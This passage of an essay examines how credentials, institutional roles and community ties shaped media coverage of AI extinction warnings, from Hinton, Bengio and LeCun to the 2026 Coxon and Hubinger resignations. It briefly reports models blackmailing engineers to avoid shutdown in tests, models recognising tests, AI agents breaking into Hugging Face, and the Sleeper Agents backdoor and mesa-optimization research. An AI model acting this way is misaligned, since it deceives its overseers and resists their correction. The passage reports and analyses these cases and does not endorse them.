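The argument from Hinton's legacy is also weaker than it looks. We are right to trust people more when they criticise their own work than when they praise it, but saying that an invention might end the human race also implies that it is the most powerful thing anybody has ever invented. *Nature*'s editors made this complaint about technology companies, whose investors may like the idea of an all-powerful machine. The complaint has less force against a retired professor, but his willingness to criticise himself still shows only that he is sincere.

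We can test whether skill in building neural networks carries over to forecasting their effects on society by looking at a forecast whose deadline has passed.

### The radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that AI would do a better job within five years, or ten at most. Fortune (2026) also reports that he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. He was on stage with Bengio and Rich Sutton, another leading AI researcher. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that nobody pushed back and that the logic seemed compelling at the time. Deep learning had just transformed image recognition, and radiologists' work involves interpreting images.

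Both of Hinton's deadlines have now passed. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 per cent more than in 2016. The number in the United States rose by about 10 per cent in ten years, and hospitals still cannot find enough. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that "the exact opposite of this prediction has happened".

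The software did improve. A radiologist at the Mayo Clinic helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes each time she examines a kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, a radiologist in Alicante says that AI reads emergency chest and bone X-rays about as well as an ordinary radiologist, though not as well as a specialist. AI also creates work, because on chest X-rays it tends to mistake a nipple for a possible tumour, and somebody then has to check. Other Spanish radiologists say that better images have increased the demand for scans, that their job includes weighing a patient's symptoms and history, and that European law requires a human to supervise the software.

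Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his prescription. The prediction, that networks would learn to read scans very well, lay within his expertise and was too early but not foolish. He went wrong in advising people to stop training radiologists, because that advice also depended on things any radiologist could have told him, though none was on the stage: what radiologists do all day, how many scans doctors order when scanning gets better, and who takes the blame for a mistake.

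In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had been thinking only of image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. This is a fair correction of the prediction, but it does not justify his advice, since radiology students train for the whole job. Hospitals that had followed the advice would now be even shorter of staff.

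Hinton's critics do not always use his radiology advice carefully. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, sets it against a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the results. On the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, uses Hinton's admission to argue that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs, but one profession is limited evidence for such a general claim.

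Hinton's mistake about radiology bears on some parts of the extinction warning more than others. Some steps in the warning concern how networks learn and whether anybody can control their goals, and here his knowledge is relevant. Others concern how companies, governments and armies would react, and here he is in the same position as he was with hospitals. He has at least become more modest, since in 2016 he thought the outcome was obvious and he now says nobody knows how to estimate the risk. He expected the end of radiology too soon and, until about 2023, expected general-purpose AI too late, so he may be overestimating the danger or underestimating it.

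### Are chatbots conscious?

Hinton also believes that current AI systems are conscious. In January 2026 he told Andrew Marr that AI systems that handle both images and text already have subjective experiences, according to LBC's *AI has achieved consciousness, says 'Godfather' of tech*. In June he said "I believe they're already conscious", and in October he told the Telegraph that AI has "just as much subjective experience as we do".

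Hinton's usual evidence is that chatbots sometimes notice when researchers are testing them. The researchers then write that the chatbot was "aware" of the test, and he says that in ordinary speech being aware and being conscious are much the same thing. The obvious objection is that a thermostat could be "aware" of the temperature in this sense. Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* reports critics' argument that a model can recognise a test without experiencing anything. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) adds that the Telegraph interview did not identify the paper he relied on, so readers could not check it.

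Hinton often uses a more interesting argument in lectures. A chatbot has a camera and a robot arm, and somebody secretly puts a prism in front of the camera, so the chatbot points to the wrong place when it tries to point at an object. When it learns about the prism, it says that the object was really straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it off to one side. Hinton thinks the chatbot is using the words exactly as we do. In his view, we too are reporting how the world would have to be for our senses to be accurate, not describing a private inner theatre. Many philosophers would answer that the example shows only that a machine can use the phrase correctly, and leaves open whether it feels anything. Hinton's skill with neural networks does not help him here, because the disagreement is about what consciousness is.

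Other people who know the technology well disagree with Hinton. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton warns humans must learn to care about AI* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, says AI systems cannot feel, experience or suffer. LeCun regards talk of AI consciousness as an illusion.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, made a claim similar to Hinton's about chatbot consciousness in 2022, and Google fired him. The host of the Big Technology podcast, who interviewed both men, noticed that most people still disagreed with Hinton but were much more willing to give his view some credence. One listener wrote that Hinton was probably wrong but that he was "Hinton because he's willing to make this bet". In Bulgaria, Dir.bg's *"Кръстникът на AI" вярва, че чатботовете може да имат съзнание* said that Lemoine had been a priest in a Gnostic church with exotic beliefs, and called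 Hinton's statement the most interesting because he understands how the models work.

This is close to the comparison Merton had in mind, with an obscure man and a famous one making nearly the same claim. The comparison is imperfect, because chatbots improved enormously in those four years and people had become used to talking to them. The biographical details in the Bulgarian article are more telling. Lemoine's religion made the claim look eccentric and Hinton's Nobel Prize made it look brave, though neither has much to do with whether a chatbot is conscious.

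### The third laureate

Anyone who cites Hinton and Bengio's Turing Award as a reason to trust their warnings also has to account for LeCun, who shared the award with them for the same body of work. IT之家's *AI 教父”辛顿再抛悲观论* reports that LeCun had recently dismissed the idea that AI will cause human extinction as divorced from reality. The Chinese site noted that not every "godfather of AI" is as gloomy as Hinton. Most English-language reports in 2023 did not mention this.

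LeCun told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that today's AI is in important ways less intelligent than a cat, which understands the physical world, remembers things and can plan a little. He thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they are, and that reaching it will take a different design that lets engineers build in goals and limits. Hinton thinks that current systems already understand what they are saying. In July 2025 he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that LeCun was too optimistic. He also put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20 per cent. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that he cited as evidence language models' attempts to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. The models did this in tests that researchers had set up, but the theory of instrumental goals predicts such behaviour.

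LeCun worked for Meta until 2025 and then founded his own AI company, so he has had more to gain from optimism than Hinton has from pessimism. He does have arguments, and his financial interest is a reason to examine them carefully. The two men disagree about what existing methods can lead to, and we cannot tell which of them is right from a medal for inventing those methods.

Price argues that when experts disagree, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before we should take it seriously. Emergency rooms treat many people with chest pain as heart attack patients, although most are not, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is much worse than examining someone who isn't. Similarly, scientists who want to set aside the risk of extinction have a much heavier burden of proof than those who want to investigate it. They must be extremely sure, and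 Price doubts that they have considered the chance that they are mistaken.

This argument faces a well-known problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a large enough disaster deserves attention however unlikely it is, anybody can demand attention by inventing one. Price answers that we must rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are not tiny anyway.

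The best reason to pay attention to credentials seems to me to be that nobody has time to examine every prophecy of doom, and a distinguished scientist's endorsement is a reasonable way to choose among them. This also limits what credentials can do. Once Hinton and Bengio had shown that the argument deserved a hearing, it deserved one whenever anybody stated it properly, including Yudkowsky. That doesn't extend to his 99 per cent estimate of doom, which neither laureate endorses.

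### Hinton and Huang

Jensen Huang made the most famous attack on Hinton's authority in an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times on 23 September 2026. When Klein asked about Hinton's estimate, Huang said it had no basis in science or research. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). He called such predictions hurtful because they might frighten young people out of going to college, and said the doomers' track record was "literally horrible". *Don't ship the product* (Dina 2026) adds that Huang cited the advice about radiologists and called Hinton's warnings irresponsible.

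Huang was right that a scientist's guess is still a guess, and the radiologists are a fair example. But he wanted no more predictions, while he himself predicts that AI will create jobs and, according to Geo News (2026), has put the chance of extinction by 2030 at virtually nil. If nobody can calculate the risk scientifically, his near-zero estimate has no scientific basis either.

Hinton had already conceded part of the point. In August he told CNN that estimates like his were a "wild guess", since there was not enough evidence for precise probabilities. When the Guardian put Huang's criticism to him in October, he answered with the example of a bus that has a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes his explanation: "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk." Using a figure to convey seriousness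 is honest, but a number looks like a measurement, and newspapers that print "10 to 20 per cent" in a headline give it a precision he does not claim. The bus comparison is also imperfect, because a bus company could calculate its 10 per cent from past crashes.

Price had answered a similar objection three years earlier, arguing that nobody had run large trials on the shuttle's seals either, and that people who manage risks must often work with rough expert estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. So Huang's complaint is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but not to ignore the danger.

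Hinton also questioned Huang's motives, telling NDTV that people like Huang have "a large financial interest" in not slowing down because Nvidia wants to sell more chips. Some outlets presented his remarks about Nvidia as a reply to Huang, but NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* appeared just before the Klein interview. Geo News quotes similar comments he made to CNN but gives no date, so those may be earlier too. Huang does have that financial interest, but this proves little by itself. Hinton has at least applied the same rule to his own praise of Google.

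The two men are closer on policy than this quarrel suggests. Huang told Klein that companies should not release products they cannot control, supported outside safety auditors, and said that if laboratories could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Dina opened the article with these remarks, ahead of the attack on Hinton, and they would have fit in a speech by Bengio.

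### The critics who warned about something else

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender warned about AI before Hinton did, and they have the academic credentials that Yudkowsky lacks. In 2018 Gebru, who has a doctorate from Stanford, and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They found error rates below 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men and as high as 35 per cent for darker-skinned women, a result that anybody with the photographs could check.

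At the end of 2020 Gebru lost her job as a leader of Google's AI ethics team after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Hinton was working for the company at the time. In August 2023 Rolling Stone published an article about Gebru, Buolamwini and three other women who had spent years warning about discrimination by AI systems, and contrasted the attention they got with the attention Hinton got when he resigned. A few months earlier, CNN had asked Hinton about Gebru and her colleagues, and he replied that their concerns were different from his and not as existentially serious.

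If AI might kill everybody, Hinton has a point that this threat is more serious than present harms, since a small chance of losing eight billion people can outweigh a great deal of certain injustice. But that comparison depends on a probability he calls a wild guess. The injustice was already happening, so a reporter who wanted warnings backed by evidence would have gone to Gebru first.

Why she received less deference is harder to establish. Sex and race may well have played a part, as the Rolling Stone article suggests. But Hinton was also much more eminent, the end of the world is bigger news than a biased computer program, and it is more surprising when an inventor turns against his invention than when an ethics researcher finds an ethical problem. Comparing two cases cannot separate these causes, but it does show that a doctorate and good evidence were not enough to get the hearing Hinton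 got.

Journalists did not ignore these critics either. Gebru's departure from Google made international news, and TIME published an admiring profile of Bender in 2023. Although Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington who does not consider herself an AI researcher, the magazine called her one of the industry's most formidable critics and said her work had helped shape lawmakers' views on bias and regulation. In 2020 she and a co-author imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islanders, learns to predict their replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It fails when the other islander needs help fending off a bear, because it has learned the patterns of the messages without knowing what they are about.

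Bender and Gebru used the phrase "stochastic parrots" for the same idea in the paper that led to Gebru's departure. They argued that a language model strings words together according to probability, with no reference to meaning. In *Living with Alien Beings*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, Hinton called the claim that language models are just stochastic parrots a "crazy idea". He thinks they could not predict the next word of a complicated argument so well without understanding it.

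Bender's expertise in language is directly relevant to this dispute, perhaps as relevant as Hinton's expertise in neural networks. If she is right, the systems Hinton fears are further away than he thinks, and the immediate danger is that people will trust output from machines that don't understand it. But understanding may matter less to safety than either of them suggests, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did the damage whether or not they understood what a company is.

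## What institutional position added

Unlike a prize for past work, a post gives a scientist a subject to deal with now, usually with a staff and a deadline, and reporters can quote the office as well as the person. Hinton told the reporter behind Obsolete that the biggest change in recent years was that "people who are hard to dismiss" were calling AI dangerous. His example was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had gone with him to China to warn the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai. Schmidt has no Turing Award, but having run one of the world's largest companies is enough to get a meeting.

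### Bengio's official roles

Bengio has official standing as well as prizes. In July 2023 he testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He told the senators that governments could influence four things: who has access to powerful AI, how well its goals match ours, how much raw intelligence it has, and how much it can do in the world. Yudkowsky had worked for twenty years on matching AI's goals to ours, but the senators heard about the problem from two professors and a chief executive.

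That November, the governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England chose Bengio to chair a report on what scientists know about the dangers of advanced AI. He and his colleagues produced an interim version in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed, and 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. A second edition followed in February 2026.

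The first full edition makes much more cautious claims than its chair does. It lists loss of control as one danger among many, along with scams, cyberattacks, biological weapons and lost jobs, and it recommends no policies. It describes agreement among experts that the AI systems of the time could not escape human control, but disagreement about later ones. Some experts thought escape implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but bad enough to deserve attention.

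A document like this suits newspapers because governments have already vouched for its experts. A reporter can write that experts from 30 countries disagree about loss of control without first deciding whether they are competent. Anybody can post on LessWrong, often under a pseudonym. Other users vote on the posts and criticise them in the comments, sometimes more thoroughly than a journal's referees would. But a high score shows an outsider only that LessWrong's users liked the post, so the reporter must judge the argument alone, perhaps in an afternoon, or find somebody else to judge it.

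The chair's title can also mislead readers. When Bengio told the Wall Street Journal that extinction could come within a decade, he was speaking for himself, but a reader who sees his title next to that remark may take it for the panel's finding.

Bengio also runs LawZero, a laboratory he founded, so when reporters ask what he is doing about the danger, he can point to a research programme with a proposed solution. LawZero's first donors included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, which had also given MIRI millions. This is no reason to distrust LawZero, but journalists who find effective altruist funding revealing in the case of Berkeley organisations should apply the same standard to LawZero.

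### An article in *Science* and a paper from MIRI

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024, had 25 authors, including Bengio, Hinton, Russell, the Chinese Turing laureate Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. It revised earlier recommendations that companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper warned that unchecked progress could end in human extinction, and called on governments to prepare rules that would tighten automatically if AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed.

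MIRI's researchers usually published elsewhere. In 2019 the institute's website carried a paper by Evan Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, and directed readers to a public archive of research papers, LessWrong and a related forum for alignment researchers. Hubinger, the lead author, later joined Anthropic.

The paper concerns a way training might go wrong. A network trained to score well on some measure may simply learn to do the task, but it may also become a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own, which Hubinger and his colleagues call mesa-optimization. Its goal need not match the measure, because a different goal might have scored just as well in training. Evolution similarly favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but produced people who use contraception. They asked when a network would become such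 a system and what goal it would have.

The MIRI paper is more original research than the *Science* article, which is a short policy commentary with no new experiments. The article drew on worries that alignment researchers had discussed for years, such as the possibility that a capable system could exploit weaknesses in the tests meant to catch it. But reporters trust *Science*'s editors, and its press office alerts newsrooms to upcoming articles. Reporters could also cover the article without understanding mesa-optimization, and it included recommendations for governments.

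They had also kept to wording that 25 people could defend. They wrote that extinction could happen, not that it almost certainly would. Their caution justified part of their better treatment.

### Kokotajlo and "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo's career shows that a rationalist forecaster could gain some of this standing by working for the right company. He had been a researcher in Katja Grace's group in Berkeley, and in 2021 he posted "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year guess at AI progress, on LessWrong. Few people outside the rationalist community noticed it. He then worked at OpenAI, and resigned in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly.

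Two months later, the New York Times reported Kokotajlo's worries under a headline about OpenAI "insiders". He put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent, closer to Yudkowsky's figure than to Hinton's. But the story was mainly about OpenAI's conduct, which he knew first-hand. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed an open letter that he and other employees published that day, asking AI companies to let their staff voice concerns without fear of retaliation.

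In April 2025 he published "AI 2027" with four colleagues, including the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander. It follows, month by month, a fictional company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Each generation of the system helps build the next, until the company's staff can no longer follow what the AI is doing. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and the AI kills everyone by about 2030. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, and a handful of people are left with enormous power.

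Roose, the New York Times columnist, visited the group and introduced Kokotajlo by his former job at OpenAI. He had doubts about the forecast and quoted the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought it had no basis in scientific evidence. The column did not defer to the group or portray it as a sect. That May, Vice President JD Vance told another Times columnist that he had read the forecast.

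The dates in "AI 2027" also made it easier to report on, because readers could compare them with events. Opponents soon made that comparison. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Kokotajlo told Obsolete that this was "deranged and/or dishonest". Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so Sacks had spoken too soon, although one break-in falls far short of the forecast's ending.

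### Coxon and Hubinger

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they trusted nobody else to get there first. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models.

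Hubinger, by then Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He thought current models posed little risk and the danger would come from systems that improve themselves. His colleague Samuel Marks added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

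Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills (2026) in the Axios article *Scoop*. People with better claims to attention had already said similar things. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Joe Benton, a teammate of Coxon's at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had left Anthropic's safety team in late August and later wrote that "we may not survive this". But Coxon, who had not worked on safety, became famous. He resigned after a summer in which AI agents had attacked real companies, and he accused two employers by name.

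Headline writers treated Coxon much as they had treated Hinton in 2023. The headline of Booth's (2026) TIME article begins *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* and continues, "Now He's Afraid It Could Kill Us". It presents him as an inventor who turns against his invention, although he was one of hundreds of people doing similar work. In The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, "doomsayer" is a word from the coverage of sects, and "saw" presents him as an eyewitness.

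Coxon told Mills that the models "know when they're being tested", and that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he feared it would. Mills's headline called him a whistleblower. He rejects the term because he revealed no secrets and only repeated in public what researchers say to one another. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he says that today's AI is safe for people to use.

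The main claim in Coxon's post was about what people in the laboratories believe. His job makes him an excellent witness to that and a good one to how their models behave, but it gives him little special knowledge of what a superintelligence would do. His colleagues' beliefs are also weaker evidence than they appear, because people who were already worried about AI chose to work at Anthropic, which is known for the same worry. Marks's remark is ambiguous in the same way. Senior staff may be more concerned because they know more, or because Anthropic's founders started out concerned and hired people like themselves.

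### Hinton on Newsnight

On 9 September Victoria Derbyshire of BBC *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether he agreed with Hubinger's figure. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* gives his full answer. He said the risk was extremely hard to estimate because "we've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us". He thought it "very foolish" to assume that it was as low as 1 per cent, and 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but nobody knew how to give a sensible one. When Derbyshire repeated the figure back to him, he said yes, and she replied, "Wow... oh my God."

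Hinton had given much the same figure on BBC radio in 2024, before it caused shock. Newsnight's post on X, which NDTV Profit reproduced, quoted only the end of the exchange and left out his caution that nobody can estimate the risk. Hubinger had offered a personal guess, and Hinton had called it reasonable without making a calculation of his own, but viewers could easily conclude that a Nobel laureate had checked an Anthropic scientist's calculation. Hinton had also agreed to 10 per cent, while Hubinger had said more than that.

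An essay in Prospect, a British magazine, complained that journalists had hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Its main example was Derbyshire's reply, which is a fair choice, since she could have asked Hinton why he chose 10 per cent instead of 2 or 50. But she did ask how AI could kill people, and he described viruses and cyberattacks and said engineers must design systems that do not want to do such things. Her viewers heard more about the mechanism than readers of many longer features on the rationalists did.

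### Hubinger's earlier job

Hubinger came to Anthropic from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. The *Evan Hubinger* page on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, describes him as a former MIRI research fellow, and his CV dates the fellowship from November 2019. CBS News, IBTimes Australia and NDTV Profit introduced him by his position at Anthropic. The Hindustan Times article about the two colleagues does mention MIRI, in its last sentence about him, after naming his university. Prospect named MIRI as the home of Soares and Yudkowsky one paragraph after introducing Hubinger, but did not connect him with it there.

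His MIRI fellowship deserved a mention because he gives less independent support to Yudkowsky's argument than his job title implies. Readers who learned only that an Anthropic scientist feared extinction might suppose that his work on Anthropic's models had frightened him, but he was writing about the danger in 2019, before those models existed. Readers who knew MIRI only from stories about prophets might also have been surprised to learn that a leading laboratory had put a former MIRI fellow in charge of alignment science.

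Hubinger did more at Anthropic than repeat MIRI's opinions with a better title. His "more than 10 per cent" could mean almost any figure above 10, but he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, which would hardly reassure Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anthropic also gave him large models to experiment on, and so better evidence. In "Sleeper Agents", a paper from January 2024, he and his colleagues trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Because the researchers put the behaviour there on purpose, the experiment cannot show that models will develop such behaviour by themselves. It does show that developers might fail to train it out, which his 2019 paper had discussed only in theory.

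### Coxon's background

Coxon had rationalist ties too, and the press reported them. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Hindustan Times profile published about a week after he resigned, reports that he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and joined a circle of London rationalists after university. He lived at Newspeak House, a residence and event space for people interested in technology and politics. He said on X that he relates to rationalists but opposes some practices associated with them, such as polyamory and veganism. These details took up a few paragraphs in the middle of a long article. Before them came his mathematics medals and a story about buying hundreds of chicken nuggets, which presented him as clever and likeable. If Coxon had been running a rationalist institute, a reporter might well have opened with his rationalist ties.

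Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who has long disagreed with Yudkowsky, thought reporters had missed the real story. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argued that Coxon was "an EA before he was a hands-on AI researcher" and had joined the laboratories to change them from inside. He cited as evidence a 2022 grant of about $20,000 from a foundation close to effective altruism, though he admitted that the exact figure was "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public. He also pointed out that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, had for years advised people to take jobs at AI companies.

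The profile contains a good reply to this. A friend had tried to persuade Coxon to leave pretraining, arguing that it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. Someone who had infiltrated OpenAI to slow it down probably would not have spent three years making models more capable. Goertzel is right that Coxon did not discover the danger at work, but Coxon may have worried about it the way many people worry about something they enjoy doing.

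### Whether fear sells

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that Coxon's and Hubinger's posts had shocked her. According to IBTimes Australia, she added that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. When a company's staff say its product could kill everyone, they are also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. The warnings did not scare investors off. When Anthropic listed in November, the sale valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), though it closed its first day at $1.3 trillion.

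Critics on the left add that the warnings distract from harm that AI companies already do. In the Prospect essay, Emily Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and the writer argues that enthusiasts and doomers both advertise the technology's awesome power. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that governments that write rules for a "future fantasy" will neglect existing technology.

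Critics on the right complain that the companies want the rules. AI enthusiasts told the Hindustan Times' profile writer that Coxon's exit was part of a coordinated plot to obtain global regulations that favour the largest companies. This is Andreessen's theory of Baptists and Bootleggers applied to new people. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper with a conservative tradition, published *INVESTIGATION*, which traced the jobs, donors and forum accounts of people behind the July letter and noted that Anthropic had donated to two members of Congress who introduced AI bills that month. The donations are a legitimate subject for reporters, but the other links mostly show that people who worry about AI know and fund one another. They do not show that anybody planned Coxon's resignation. He says he decided alone and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who spread his message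 quickly.

The usual reply to the marketing theory, that these insiders resigned or gave up money, is partly true. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth. OpenAI dropped its threat to take the shares after reporters exposed it, so he kept them. Hubinger neither resigned nor gave anything up when he posted, and after several years at Anthropic he probably owns a good deal of its stock.

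Coxon's case is mixed. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. But he kept his shares in OpenAI, which private investors valued at $1.25 trillion that November, so the headline saying he "gave up his equity" was true only of Anthropic. At Stanford on 9 November the political scientist Rob Reich asked why he did not give up the OpenAI shares too. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* takes its title from Coxon's answer. He agreed that it was "blood money" and said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. After people ridiculed him online, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, but did not name any.

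So Coxon made a real sacrifice, though a smaller one than early readers might have supposed. His demands are better evidence against the marketing theory. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he said at a protest outside its headquarters that the company should refuse to build AI that improves itself. Investors who value a company at $1.5 trillion are paying mainly for growth and would be unlikely to welcome that. A freeze could preserve the leading companies' lead over their rivals, as some regulations do, but it would also stop them from selling better models.

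The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also argued, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing extinction, mainly through cultural pressure, and sometimes withhold permission, especially at Anthropic. If companies wanted to spread the fear, he reasoned, they would encourage such talk, and worried staff would not keep resigning in order to speak. Hubinger and Marks complicate this argument, since both spoke bluntly about extinction while working for Anthropic. The company at first declined to comment on the posts, then told CBS News that it had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". That statement is much milder than Hubinger's wording, and looks more like damage control than a campaign to spread fear. Hinton told Kennedy in November that he was pleased Anthropic was warning about its own technology.

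An insider's warning about AI may be sincere and correct even if it helps their employer sell shares. The theory that such warnings are marketing is mainly a reason not to rely on an insider's word alone. It does not weaken an argument that readers can examine for themselves, and it does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no AI product to sell.

The insiders did help the two MIRI authors. Soares told the magazine Intelligencer, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention. He said that when he went to Washington after Coxon's resignation to meet one representative, about six came through the room, asking how much time they had and what they should do. At least one member of Congress, the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, had already taken the danger seriously before the resignation, after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

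## What membership in a community took away

Coxon and Hubinger had ties to the rationalists, but reporters introduced them by their jobs. Yudkowsky had no comparable job, so reporters introduced him by his community, which by 2026 had a bad reputation. Former members had alleged abuse, investigators had linked a splinter group to several killings, and prosecutors had accused a young man who feared extinction by AI of firebombing the home of OpenAI's chief executive. A reader might reasonably wonder whether the rationalists are a cult, and whether that would matter to the argument about AI.

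### What makes a group a cult

Scholars of religion mostly avoid the word "cult" because using it prejudges a group, and they say "new religious movement" instead. Psychiatrists have used "cult" more freely. In 1991 the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied political indoctrination in China, gave three marks of a cult: members come to worship a charismatic leader, the group subjects them to coercive persuasion, and the leaders exploit them for money, sex or something else. "High-demand group" is a milder term for an organisation that takes over its members' time, friendships and money.

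All three of Lifton's marks concern how a group treats people, and a group could show them while believing something true. People use the word "cult" more loosely in everyday speech. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking and does not study cults professionally, guessed that people have five to ten traits in mind and start to call a group "cult-y" when it shows three or four. He thought the rationalists obviously had one of them, strong beliefs that differ from those of the surrounding society. Most new political movements also have such beliefs.

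### Leverage Research and the Zizians

The fullest account of the damage is *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an article by the rationalist Ozy Brennan, published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025. It draws on interviews with ten people who had belonged to troubled groups or known them well, including Brennan's former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties gave Brennan access that outside reporters rarely get, and also a reason to be kind to the community as a whole. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs and thinks that some of them did no harm.

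Leverage Research, an independent organisation, set out to build a complete theory of the mind. Its researchers charted the connections between people's goals and beliefs. They also practised "belief reporting", in which people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Somebody briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. Some researchers later came to think that mental processes could spread between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but in the end rival factions fought with occult rituals. Trainers broke people down in sessions lasting hours, and some trainers had panic attacks themselves. Most researchers had nobody outside to consult, because they lived together and dated one another, and Leverage provided their meals and handled their post.

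Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, took part of its philosophy from a role-playing game. Its leader, whom Brennan calls an alleged rapist, persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve wonders once he stopped being depressed. If that was true, any sacrifice that might cure him was worthwhile. Some arguments about AI similarly hold that a huge but uncertain benefit outweighs any personal sacrifice.

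Neither group was campaigning about AI, though Leverage had helped to organise early effective altruist gatherings. A complaint from Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, comes closer to the campaigners. In 2021 she posted a long account on LessWrong of secrecy and mental strain around the institute, and compared the institute with Leverage. Other members disputed parts of her account in the comments. A cult of the kind Lifton described would be very unlikely to allow such an argument in public on its own website.

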